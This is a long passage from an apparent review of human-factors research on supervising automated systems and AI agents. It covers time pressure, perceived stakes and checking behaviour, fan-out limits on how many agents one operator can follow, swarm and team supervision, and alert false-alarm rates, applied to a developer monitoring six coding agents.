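Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people depend more on AI, but their results do not test this directly. They gave 36 military cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone attack, then analyzed how often participants attacked and how responsible they felt. They reported no effect of time pressure on how often participants attacked. Felt responsibility, on a scale from −100 to 100, averaged 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4. Salatino and colleagues take the lower rating as support for the idea that pressure may cause overreliance. How often participants followed wrong advice would have been better evidence, because people can feel less responsible for a rushed decision whether or not they followed advice.

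### Less looking or worse decisions

Only the experiments with a movable window, together with McCarley's eye tracking, show directly that people consult less information when time is short. In the luggage search this was mainly true of harmless bags. The other results concern what people decided:

- Tatasciore and Loft found less accurate decisions, which may have come from less reading, worse reading or more compliance.
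- Coury and Boulette found more wrong and missing answers, without a record of which numbers or parts of the shape students looked at.
- Rosbach and colleagues found final estimates closer to the AI's, without a measure of how closely the experts examined the tissue.
- The strike planners asked for automated plans more often, which is a form of consulting the system but does not show whether they checked those plans.

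In all of these experiments, people were already at the display when the clock started and had to decide within seconds or minutes. A developer overseeing many agents can also respond to a deadline by not opening the display at all, which none of the experiments allowed.

*Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches* (Cambronero-Delgadillo, Körner and colleagues) comes a little closer because its participants had to divide their time. They searched two displays of 15 letters, one after the other, under time pressure, and could leave the first early. They remained accurate on the first display but did worse on the second. If the same happens with traces, a developer who always starts with agent A would tend to neglect E and F when time runs short. Sorting the agents by how urgently they need attention would at least put the less urgent ones last.

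## What perceived stakes do to checking

The cost-benefit rule predicts that operators check more when the stakes are higher. The few experiments on this support it only in part. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a study of why people rely too much on AI advice, calls the way incentives work in such decisions "largely unexplored".

### Creating stakes in a laboratory

Researchers can't put participants in real danger, so they create stakes by other means. The most common is a bonus that shrinks with each wrong decision. Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, instead told half their participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they did badly. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, used a cover story, describing the same search task to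 some students as cancer screening and to others as sorting tissue. Hoesterey and Onnasch built a virtual-reality testbed in which people walk along a ramp, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground, and may fall if they make a mistake.

Participants often expected consequences that never came. Sato and colleagues did not make anyone repeat the session, and Wiczorek and Meyer scored both groups with the same point system. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, promised one group a bonus of up to £4.50 and another up to £1.50, then paid everyone £4.50. Differences in behaviour between the groups therefore had to come from what participants believed about the stakes.

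The same is true of operators at work, who decide whether to check before they know how much harm a mistake would do. Under the cost-benefit rule, their behaviour depends on the loss they expect. In the six-agent example, a developer who thinks D's conversion of old orders is routine will probably check it like a routine job, even if an error would destroy the records.

Some researchers ask participants how risky the task feels. In Sato's experiment, the threatened group rated the risk at 44 on a scale from 5 to 60, and the other group rated it at 30. People in the virtual-reality testbed also rated the high ramp as riskier, but their ratings fell between the first and last rounds even though the consequence of a mistake stayed the same.

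### When a mistake seems dangerous

In Wiczorek and Meyer's study, 72 students saw a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and decided whether it contained a 3. An automated system gave either an alarm, indicating a 3, or an all-clear. Students could answer at once or give up 2 points to see the picture for another three seconds. Each student used one of three systems, which made different kinds of error.

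| System | Alarms that were right | All-clears that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 80% |
| Prone to false alarms | 60% | 80% |
| Prone to misses | 80% | 60% |

A right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. A second look lost students 2 points, so it raised their expected score only if it increased the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points (0.10 × 20 = 2). The scoring was the same under both stories, so students who cared only about points had no reason to look again more often when the story was about cancer.

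Students given the cancer story re-checked more often, but almost entirely when their system was prone to false alarms. They re-checked both its alarms and its all-clears, although its all-clears were as reliable as those of the balanced system. Across all three systems, the story affected re-checking of all-clears more than of alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer think this is because missing a dangerous event seems worse than reacting to a false alarm.

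Each combination of system and story had only about 12 students, and the difference between systems only just reached statistical significance. The stories also differed in signal colors and system names, as well as danger. The cancer version had red and green signals from an "alarm system", while the other had two shades of blue from a "decision aid", and red may prompt caution by itself.

An agent's report that it has finished is a kind of all-clear for a developer. If the result carries over to agents, high stakes should make the developer more suspicious of these reports, especially from an agent that has often raised false alarms.

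The virtual-reality experiment measured checking more directly. Its 65 participants had to diagnose the atmosphere on another planet and apply the right coating to a ramp before crossing it. For 31 participants, an automated aid only narrowed down the possible diagnoses, so they still needed to open readings. For the other 34, the aid named the diagnosis and the coating, so they could skip the readings, although the researchers had told them always to verify the diagnosis.

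The people with the complete diagnosis opened fewer of the necessary readings, and their checking declined as the session went on. They opened more at 70 metres than at half a metre, and the decline was much smaller. Their trust ratings for the aid did not differ between the two heights, so they seem to have checked more because a mistake would have been worse, not because they thought one was more likely.

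The aid was always right, so the experiment can't show whether the extra checks would have caught an error. They might not have, because some of the life-support students opened contradictory readings without taking them in. The researchers also excluded three people who never checked anything, so the results slightly overstate how careful the participants were.

Sato and colleagues found that the threat of a repeat session, which was meant to raise the stakes, had no clear effect on where participants looked or on how quickly and accurately they responded. The 40 participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while an alarm system monitored four gauges. Each 20-minute block had 14 real alarms and 6 false ones. One possible reason for the lack of a clear effect is that the system never missed a fault, so looking at the gauges between alarms would have revealed nothing. Some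 participants may have noticed this.

Sato's paper provides only weak evidence for the increased trust mentioned in its title. When tracking became harder, trust in the alarm system's performance rose from 45.2 to 48.5 in the threatened group and fell from 46.3 to 42.8 in the other group. The data favoured some interaction between risk and tracking difficulty by 4.6 to 1, but favoured a rise within the threatened group by only 1.9 to 1. The harder tracking task also did not raise people's workload ratings, so the experiment provides little evidence about how risk and workload combine.

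### Paying to verify advice

The clearest evidence that stakes increase checking comes from the vehicle management task. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) let participants check the aid's advice with a calculator but charged them for using it. The payment scheme made some decisions riskier than others.

On high-risk decisions, participants used the calculator more and rejected more of the wrong advice. They also reported a higher workload, which Loft and colleagues consider acceptable because people caught more errors.

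Participants with a more transparent display used the calculator less than those with a simpler one. Their decisions were no more accurate, and their workload was no different. High-risk decisions took longer than low-risk ones with the simpler display, but not with the more transparent one.

Loft and colleagues count the drop in checking as a benefit because people saved time and fees without losing accuracy. That is reasonable for this task, but less reasonable when an agent's explanation may leave out what the agent missed.

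### Asking for more detail

Tatasciore and colleagues found that risk had almost no effect when students could choose how much detail to see. In their first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions and could choose the display for 50 of them.

A short preview before each mission showed the importance of each capability, the conditions on the map and a risk label, "Low" in blue or "High" in red. A wrong choice reduced the student's bonus, which could reach 30 Australian dollars, by more on a high-risk mission than on a low-risk one. The student then rated the mission's difficulty from 1 to 10 and picked a display if there was a choice. The advice appeared next, and the student had up to 24 seconds to decide.

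The students chose the detailed display on 39% of missions. They chose it on 37% of low-risk missions and 40% of high-risk ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.10). Difficulty mattered much more, with an average difficulty rating of 5.5 for missions on which students asked for detail and 3.9 for the rest. Individuals varied widely; 12 students never chose the detailed display and 4 always did.

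In the second experiment, 88 students did three blocks of 50 missions, one with the simple display, one with the detailed display, and one with a choice. This time there were no risk labels or difficulty ratings. In the block with a choice, students started with the simple display and could click for more detail at any time during the 30 seconds they had to decide.

Students used the option on 43% of missions, although 21 never used it and 12 always did. Of those who used it at least once, 63% said afterwards that their choice depended on difficulty, such as how many conditions affected the vehicles. The average across the two experiments was 41%, but the finding about risk comes only from the first.

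That finding (p = 0.10) is consistent with a small effect but makes a large one unlikely, because the reported averages and test result imply that high risk changed the use of detail by between about −1 and +7 percentage points. Risk also made no significant difference to the students' accuracy or decision time.

Having a choice did not make students more accurate in either experiment. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that students often declined the detail because reading it takes effort. They thought it unlikely that the students felt little risk, because the same method of creating risk had changed behaviour in the calculator experiment.

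### Why the results conflict

One explanation is that difficulty is easier to sense than risk. A student who sees two equally important capabilities and three conditions on the map can tell there is work ahead, whereas a red label refers to a loss that may never happen. The second experiment supports part of this, because students said they responded to difficulty even though nobody had asked them to rate it before each choice.

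But the first experiment may exaggerate the contrast. Students rated the difficulty of each mission, but not its risk, just before choosing a display, which could have made difficulty the obvious basis for the choice. This doesn't explain the calculator experiment, in which people did respond to risk.

A better explanation may be that a paid calculation and free detail give different information. A calculator can show that the aid is wrong, whereas the detailed display mainly shows how the aid reached its answer. In Tatasciore's first experiment, the detailed display raised acceptance of right advice by only 4 percentage points. Since 80% of the advice was right, the gain was at most about 3 correct decisions per 100 missions (0.8 × 4 = 3.2). Higher stakes make a correct decision more valuable, but they add little to the value of a check that hardly improves decisions.

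The fee for checking may also matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a check costs 2 cents and raises the chance of a right decision by 10 percentage points, and that a mistake costs 10 cents on a low-risk mission and 50 cents on a high-risk one. Before the fee, the check saves an average of 1 cent on the low-risk mission and 5 cents on the high-risk one, so it is worth buying only when the risk is high. If the check were free and took no effort, it would be worthwhile on both missions, and risk would not affect whether to check.

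However, the students left the detail closed on most missions, so the effort of reading it evidently deterred them. The detail's low value therefore seems to matter more than the lack of a fee.

Students' high-risk decisions were neither slower nor more accurate, which suggests that they did not study the map more carefully instead of opening the detail.

The third possibility is that the bonuses were too small, since thirty dollars over 150 missions is only 20 cents a mission. But even smaller amounts can change behaviour, according to Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Their participants answered six hard questions about films and, in some conditions, could ask an AI system whose answers were deliberately wrong.

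In an experiment with 812 people, some gained 10 US cents for each right answer and lost 10 for each wrong one. Among those with access to an AI, these stakes cut requests for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of 6 and raised correct answers from 10% to 17%. They did not significantly increase "I don't know" answers, which cost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues wondered whether people had forgotten the stakes, so in another experiment they reminded 843 participants before every question. Requests for advice fell from 5.3 to 4.5, and "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% among people with access to the AI. The reminders may have helped, but the researchers had also stopped asking for confidence ratings, which could have encouraged guessing in the earlier experiment.

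Asking an AI system for an answer differs from checking one, and these participants had nothing to check the answers against, so the results show only that people notice stakes of 10 cents. The vehicle students also saw a risk label on every mission, which reminded them of the stakes. Small bonuses are therefore the least convincing of the three explanations, although Tatasciore and colleagues did not measure how much risk the students felt.

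A more decisive experiment would give the same people both the calculator and the detailed display, vary whether each was free, and ask how risky each mission seemed. If people used the calculator more on missions they thought riskier, even when it was free, the difference would come from what the check can reveal.

### Longer decisions without better judgement

Higher stakes can also make people try harder without making them better at spotting wrong advice. Johnson asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in pictures of computer-generated creatures. They judged 40 pictures alone, then again with advice from an AI system that was correct on 28 of them.

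The high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening, and they could lose the £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. The low-stakes group read that it was mild, and they could lose their £1.50 bonus only if their accuracy fell below 75%. With the AI's advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but followed more of the wrong advice.

This is surprising given the bonus rules. A person who accepted every recommendation would be right 70% of the time. If the bonus shrank evenly, that person would earn about two thirds of the low-stakes bonus but none of the high-stakes one, so the high-stakes group had less reason to follow the AI blindly. Johnson suggests that the pictures were hard to judge and that people who felt unsure under pressure deferred to the AI.

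Johnson also concludes that people under high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the estimates support only the weaker claim that deliberating longer didn't help them. The estimates cover cases in which a person was right at first and then saw wrong advice. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds of keeping the right answer (an odds ratio of 3.09). In the high-stakes group, the estimated odds ratio is about 1 (3.09 × 0.32), so taking longer made almost no difference.

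The groups had only 24 and 28 people. Both gave the importance of the diagnoses a median rating of 5 out of 5, so the story and the bonus may not have made the task feel much more important to the high-stakes group.

High stakes made participants better at rejecting wrong advice in Loft's experiment but not in Johnson's. This may be because Loft's participants could settle their doubts with a calculator, while Johnson's could only keep looking at the same picture.

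### Participants with little to lose

If stakes affect checking, experiments in which nothing depends on the answer may overstate how readily people accept wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found some support for this when it compared studies that disagreed about automation bias. It counts nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without, although its breakdown of the first group adds up to ten.

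Five of the studies that found automation bias used online crowd workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave experts tasks unlike their normal work. The remaining three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also gave experts tasks that suited their jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a large part of the bias may come from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly.

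This comparison can't separate stakes from expertise. Experts have more to lose in their own field, but they also know more and can recognise bad advice more easily. Several of the studies that found automation bias asked for predictions, which are harder to verify than statements about the present. In Johnson's experiment, giving novices a larger incentive did not reduce their reliance on wrong advice.

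A developer usually has both expertise and something to lose, so experiments with students and crowd workers probably underestimate how much the developer would check. But those participants dealt with one decision at a time, and in most experiments that varied the stakes, the researchers told them how serious a mistake would be. A developer monitoring six agents has to work out which mistakes would matter most. An error in F's help pages is easy to correct, whereas an error in D's conversion could damage thousands of orders.

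The red labels barely changed what the students did, so labeling D as high-risk on the display would probably help less than giving the developer a quick, independent way to verify D's work, such as a comparison of order totals before and after the conversion.

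## How many agents one person can follow

Even a quick check of agent D's work takes time that the developer could spend on the other five. How many agents one person can follow depends on how long each agent can work alone and how much of the person's time it then needs, so no single number fits every kind of work. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulations in which one operator handled anywhere from 1 to 12 aircraft or from 1 to 8 ground vehicles.

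### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents one operator can supervise at once. The usual formula uses neglect time (NT), which is how long an agent can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level.

For example, an agent might work acceptably for 10 minutes and then need the operator for 2. During the 10 minutes, the operator can help five other agents for 2 minutes each, so the total is six:

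fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1 = 10 / 2 + 1 = 6.

This assumes that the agents need help in perfect rotation. In practice, two agents will sometimes need help at once, and one will have to wait. The table shows how long it waits if neglect and interaction times keep the same averages but vary randomly, following exponential distributions. These figures also assume that the operator helps one agent at a time and notices immediately when an agent needs help.

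| Agents | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 |

With six agents, agents wait longer for help, on average, than the help takes. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit in this example is four agents, or at most five.

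The formula also assumes that the agents work independently on similar tasks. In the six-agent example, B might work well alone for an hour, but not while C is undoing B's changes. Neglect time is hard to estimate for a coding agent, which may handle one task without help and misunderstand the next from the start.

### Time spent waiting

Cummings and Mitchell extended the formula to include the time that agents spend waiting for the operator. They distinguish waits by their cause:

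- Interaction: the operator is working out what is wrong with the agent and what to tell it.
- Queue: the operator is busy with another agent.
- Lost situational awareness: the operator has not realized that the agent needs help.

Interaction time already includes the first of these, so only the queue and lost-awareness waits are added, as WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives an earlier version that looks different but produces the same result. This version includes the interaction wait in WT, then subtracts it to avoid counting it twice.

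With 2 minutes of waiting, the fan-out in the example falls from 6 to 10 / (2 + 2) + 1 = 3.5, so the operator can supervise three agents with some time to spare.

This calculation makes most sense when the wait comes from lost awareness. If the operator sits idle for 2 minutes before noticing a problem and then spends 2 minutes fixing it, each problem takes 4 minutes of the operator's time. One agent's cycle lasts 14 minutes, so the operator can handle 14 / 4 = 3.5 agents.

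A queue is different because the operator is helping another agent during the wait. If each agent waits 2 minutes in a queue, the operator still spends 2 minutes of every 14 on each one and could attend to seven agents, though each would perform poorly for 2 minutes per cycle. The revised formula excludes this arrangement because it treats all waiting as lost capacity. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as a conservative upper limit, not a prediction of exactly how many vehicles someone could control.

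In the six-agent example, B and C have probably been in conflict since about 14:20, so by 15:00 they have waited 40 minutes for a developer who doesn't know anything is wrong. If every problem took that long to notice, the fan-out would be 10 / 42 + 1, or about 1.2. The formula never gives less than 1, so it can't show when even one agent is too many.

### Four aircraft, four decision aids

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy targets at set times. Most had military or piloting experience, but none had operated drones in the field. The aircraft flew themselves. The operators monitored them, changed their plans when something unexpected happened, and in most versions gave the commands to arm and fire.

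Three people used each of four decision aids:

- Manual: a table of target times and expected arrivals.
- Passive: the same information as a colour-coded timeline of the next 15 minutes.
- Active: the timeline with highlights on periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and suggestions for avoiding them.
- Superactive: the timeline without the suggestions, but with automation that armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

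Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. Lost awareness caused the most waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 for interaction and 35 for queues. It accounted for 63% of all waiting in the 7-event session and 72% in the 13-event session.

More replanning significantly increased the waits caused by queues and by lost awareness. More automation shortened the interaction wait but had no significant overall effect on the wait caused by lost awareness. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into their formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% with the superactive aid, which left operators the least to do, and by up to 67% with the other aids.

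The researchers counted a wait as lost awareness if an aircraft needed help while the operator was doing nothing. Some of these operators may have seen the problem and been thinking about it. But the measure also leaves out problems that operators overlooked while busy with something less important, so the true share could be higher or lower than the reported figures.

Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee compared the active aid with the passive timeline in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, and were surprised that the active aid did worst. Operators did well with either aid when there was little replanning, but with more replanning those using the active aid scored significantly lower.

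The highlights seem to have led operators to focus on future problems and neglect current ones. Operators with the active aid asked to delay targets far more often, sometimes repeating a request until it succeeded. A delay that removed one conflict could create another, but the display didn't show this in advance. The predictions were also less reliable for events 15 minutes away than for those within 5 minutes. Operators overlooked aircraft that were about to arrive late, because the display marked late arrivals much less clearly.

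In response, Cummings and colleagues added a small diagram for each aircraft that showed late arrivals as well as conflicts. Before requesting a delay, the operator could select a target and see which problems the delay would probably cause. From this and a second experiment, they concluded that people did better with aids that gave local recommendations than with aids that covered the whole schedule.

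The superactive aid gave the best results on several measures, but Mitchell and colleagues report that its users more often let an aircraft destroy a friendly target by mistake. Fan-out doesn't account for how serious errors are, so automation can raise fan-out while making the operation more dangerous. These comparisons are tentative because only three people used each aid, so one unusually good or bad operator could change the ranking.

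### When more robots make things worse

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, looked for the point at which extra robots stop helping. Sixteen people supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots that collected objects from a building. After eight minutes, participants gained a point for each object collected and lost one for each robot still inside.

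The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots lost rose with every increase in team size. Scores were highest with four to six robots.

An operator with eight robots could have done as well as with six by leaving two unused. Three people did this, but most sent too many robots into the building and spent the last minute trying to get them out. A developer can make the same mistake by starting more agents than they have time to review, especially since starting one takes only a moment.

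The limit also depends on what the operator has to do for each machine. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) found that experienced drone operators could efficiently monitor the technical health of up to 15 aircraft with moderate automation, but could control the missions and cameras of only three.

Automation made a large difference to monitoring. At first, five operators each checked five aircraft by comparing 13 health readings per aircraft with a paper checklist. Each aircraft took about five minutes, so a full round took about 25 minutes, and a fault that appeared just after a check could go unnoticed for most of that time. Later versions of the display marked faults in orange or red and graphed trends.

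The figure of 15 comes from a handful of experts, so it is only a rough guide. The gap between 15 and 3 is more informative, because it suggests that a developer who could monitor a dozen healthy agents might be able to make design decisions for only a few of them.

### Telling the operator which robot to help

If people divide their attention badly, a computer might direct it for them. Crandall and colleagues used data from their first experiment to build a model of the eight-robot task. For each minute of the mission, the model ranked the states a robot could be in by how urgently each required the operator's attention. It predicted that operators who followed this ranking would score almost three points higher.

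Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots in three modes. In manual mode they chose which robot to help. In guided mode they still chose, but the display highlighted the robots the model recommended. In automatic mode they pressed "Next" and the computer chose the robot.

| | Manual | Guided | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the model | About 50% | About 60% | Over 95% |
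| Extra time per interaction, compared with manual (s) | – | About 0.6 | About 1.6 |

The predicted improvement did not appear. Average scores were lowest in automatic mode, but the differences between modes were not statistically significant, and a study of 12 people is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

One reason was that the model assumed people would help each robot as quickly as before. In automatic mode they took longer, probably because they had to work out what was happening with a robot they had not chosen. Operators who choose a robot themselves look at what the robots are doing first, so they already know something about the one they pick.

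A small equipment change also made the predictions inaccurate. Between the two experiments, a computer upgrade made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15. Crandall and colleagues had to correct the model for this before they could test it fairly. They concluded that operators should use such models for guidance and not be bound by them.

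Eight of the 12 participants liked guided mode best, and eight liked automatic mode least. Several said the highlights had drawn their attention to a robot they would otherwise have missed. Automatic mode received the lowest workload ratings, but the lower workload did not lead to better results.

For coding agents, the equivalent of guided mode would be a display that recommends which trace to read next and lets the developer ignore the advice. Like the robot model, it could only rank the problems it detects, and in the six-agent example every row reads "running".

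### One person and a hundred vehicles

The numbers are much larger for swarms, in which an operator directs many robots as a group. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one person commanding a swarm in the field. IEEE Spectrum reports that the swarm had more than 100 autonomous ground and aerial vehicles, and that commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time in a particularly difficult multi-day urban exercise.

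According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes. In the final exercise the researchers also used physiological sensors. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that workload estimates crossed the overload threshold often, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that commanders completed their missions. Frequent but brief overload can add up to a small share of the time. For example, 3% of ten hours is 18 minutes, or six periods of three minutes each.

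The commanders could handle so many vehicles because they directed them in groups. They chose a "play", a prepared plan for a group of vehicles, and made small adjustments to it. Adams compares this to a quarterback's job in American football.

Under the fan-out formula, grouping vehicles shortens the time they must work alone between interactions. If each of 100 vehicles needed 2 minutes of individual attention, each would have to work alone for 198 minutes (99 × 2). If the operator instead treated them as five agents, each a group of 20 that needed 2 minutes, each group would have to work alone for only 8 minutes (4 × 2).

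Grouping works best when the members are interchangeable. If one of 20 drones searching a field breaks down, the others can cover its area without the operator having to decide anything. But among the six coding agents, only A is designing the data format that D needs. The sixteen agents that wrote a compiler were close to a swarm while each could work on a different failing test, but not once they all ran into the same bug.

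A swarm commander also gives up some knowledge of individual vehicles. Low workload and a completed mission don't show that the commander knew where each vehicle was or which ones had failed. Not knowing may not matter while the group is doing its job. But if a play fails, the commander may have to find out which of 20 vehicles caused the problem, and grouping offers no advantage during that search.

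### Swarms that change size

Robots also break down or join during a mission. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes affect workload. In the study, 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

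Sixteen people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, in which the number of drones changed by at most two from one clip to the next. Another 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. The researchers compared the ratings after each change with ratings for a swarm of the same size that had not changed.

After small increases in the number of drones, people generally rated their workload as equal or lower, and after small decreases, as equal or higher. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as people "easing in" when the number rises and workload carrying over when it falls. These differences disappeared with changes of eight or more drones. Small changes hardly affected accuracy, but it fell after increases of eight drones and improved after decreases of eight.

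A simpler explanation for the ratings may be that people try to stay consistent with their previous rating. Someone who has just given ten drones a 5 may give eight drones something close to 5. This would make ratings too low after the number of drones increases and too high after it decreases, even if nobody felt any leftover workload. The effect could plausibly fade when two successive clips look very different.

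Hunt and colleagues also count a prediction about large changes as confirmed, but they state it in two ways. The first is that a large enough change shocks people into a mental reset that overrides the effects of small changes. The ratings and participants' comments about surprise and panic fit this version. The second is that larger changes move workload further from the baseline, but in the ratings they moved it less. Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences.

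The researchers advise adding drones gradually and removing them in larger steps. Their study offers little support for managing a developer's coding agents the same way. Participants had seven seconds to spot a missing dot, which software could do, and never had to understand what a drone was working on.

### Several operators

When there are too many agents for one person, another option is to add people. Porat and colleagues compared single operators with teams that controlled the same number of vehicles. Teams generally did better, except when the tasks were similar or the areas of interest overlapped, because teams then had to spend time coordinating.

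Gao, Cummings and Solovey studied this burden of coordination in *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*. Teams of three operators controlled nine simulated vehicles. Unknown contacts appeared on a map, and the team had to send a scouting vehicle to each one, followed by either a rescue vehicle or an armed one.

In the first experiment, ten teams tried two ways of dividing the vehicles. In functional teams, each operator controlled all three vehicles of one type. In divisional teams, each operator controlled one vehicle of every type and could handle any contact from start to finish. Functional teams were faster when contacts arrived at a steady rate, while divisional teams were faster when contacts arrived in bursts.

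Gao and colleagues also report that functional teams did significantly better overall, but the printed test result (F = 1.484, p < 0.01) can't be right, since an F value that small is far from significant with this sample. They explain the divisional teams' difficulties more clearly. These teams sent two vehicles to the same contact an average of 16.7 times per session, compared with 9.8 for functional teams. Sometimes vehicles stood idle while other contacts had no vehicle. Teams that exchanged more messages left contacts unassigned for less time.

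The second experiment, with 24 divisional teams, tested whether the display could replace some of those messages. One aid turned a contact's icon white and shrank it once somebody had sent a vehicle to it, and another listed the contacts that nobody had claimed.

| Shared information | Time to deal with a contact (s) | Chat messages | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 292 | 13.8 | 49.8 |
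| Changed icons | 277 | 5.8 | 47.8 |
| List | 262 | 5.2 | 47.5 |
| Both | 242 | 5.0 | 45.9 |

Teams were 17% faster with both aids than with neither, and they sent far fewer messages. Workload fell only slightly. With the aids, operators also spent less time in a separate view of their teammates' vehicles.

Less duplication explains only part of the gain. The white icons clearly reduced double assignments, while the list hardly did, yet teams with the list were faster than teams with the icons. Participants said the list helped them notice new contacts and ones everybody had forgotten. But it covered part of the map, and teams hid it for about a fifth of the time. The white icons also no longer showed a contact's type.

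Gao and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolstad and Endsley in which a simplified shared display improved team performance, but complete copies of teammates' screens worsened it and increased workload.

If two developers shared the six agents, a list of problems nobody had taken on would probably be more useful to each of them than the other's full screen. They would also do well to leave B and C with the same person. Otherwise each developer could tell their own agent to restore its version of the function, and the two would be working against each other, unable to see each other's instructions.

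### What self-reports can show

Evidence about office workers is largely self-reported. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, published in *Harvard Business Review*, people reported strain when they used four or more AI tools or agents.

The number resembles the limits in some of the robot experiments, but the survey counted tools used rather than agents supervised at once. A worker may use four tools one after another and never leave any of them running. People with the most demanding jobs may also use the most tools, so the strain could come from their jobs rather than the tools.

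Self-reports are the most direct evidence of whether people find their work tolerable, but much weaker evidence of how many agents someone can follow. Crandall's participants reported the least workload in automatic mode but performed no better with it. A lack of strain also doesn't prove that someone is keeping up, as the developer at 15:00 shows. Recording how long each agent waited for help would come closer to measuring the limit, provided that someone also identified the agents that needed help but never asked for it.

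## Alerts and requests for approval

An alert is any signal meant to draw the operator's attention, such as a sound, a flashing row or a message. When an agent sends an alert because it needs help, the operator doesn't have to find out by checking. Without alerts, the developer in the six-agent example has to decide when to leave other work and look. Alerts largely shift that decision to whoever wrote the alert rules, who makes it in advance.

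Alerts cover only the problems that someone thought to detect. A rule that alerts the developer when an agent has been silent for five minutes would not have triggered by 15:00, because all six agents were reporting every minute. A rule that triggers when the number of passing tests hasn't changed for 20 minutes would have alerted the developer at 14:40, and shortening the limit to five minutes would have moved the alert to 14:25. But even while the work was going well, a new test passed only about every three minutes, so five-minute gaps would have been common and many of the alerts would have been false alarms.

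### One real alert in six

Suppose a detector checks whether an agent has gone wrong. It raises an alert for 95% of faults (its sensitivity) and also for 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If there is a fault at 1% of checks, 10,000 checks give these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

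The chance that an alert is real is

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 95 / 590 = 16%,

or about one in six. A perfect sensitivity of 100% would raise this only to 17%, whereas cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%. When faults are rare, the false-alarm rate has much more influence on whether an alert is worth believing.

It can still make sense to answer every alert. With the starting values from the earlier cost-benefit example, a 20-second look after an alert saves about 203 seconds on average (0.161 × 0.7 × 1,800). The same look without an alert saves less than one second. An operator who accepted these numbers would look after every alert and almost never at other times.

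There is a 42% chance that the first five alerts are all false. An operator who judges from a few recent cases, as people seemed to in the Click or Skip experiments, could easily decide from experience that the detector is useless.

### False alarms, misses and silence

A detector's false alarms give people a reason to respond slowly to alerts or ignore them, while its misses give people a reason to keep checking for themselves when there is no alert. Researchers often call acting on an alert *compliance* and trusting that nothing is wrong when there is no alert *reliance*.

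Trust in a system's alarms and trust in its all-clears are not fully separate. The students in Wiczorek and Meyer's study also re-checked the all-clears of a system prone to false alarms. A person who sees a detector make obvious mistakes may reasonably doubt everything it reports.

A correct alert can also look false if it comes too early. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Gupta and colleagues on warnings that a car was about to skid. Drivers had less confidence in the system when more of its warnings came early, perhaps because they saw no danger yet and concluded that the system could not recognize it. But if a warning comes too late, drivers have no time to act.

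Designers often accept many false alarms to avoid missing a fault. With the values above, finding one more fault would justify about 60 unnecessary looks. That calculation only holds while the operator keeps responding to alerts, and each false alarm makes a response less likely.

### Alarm floods

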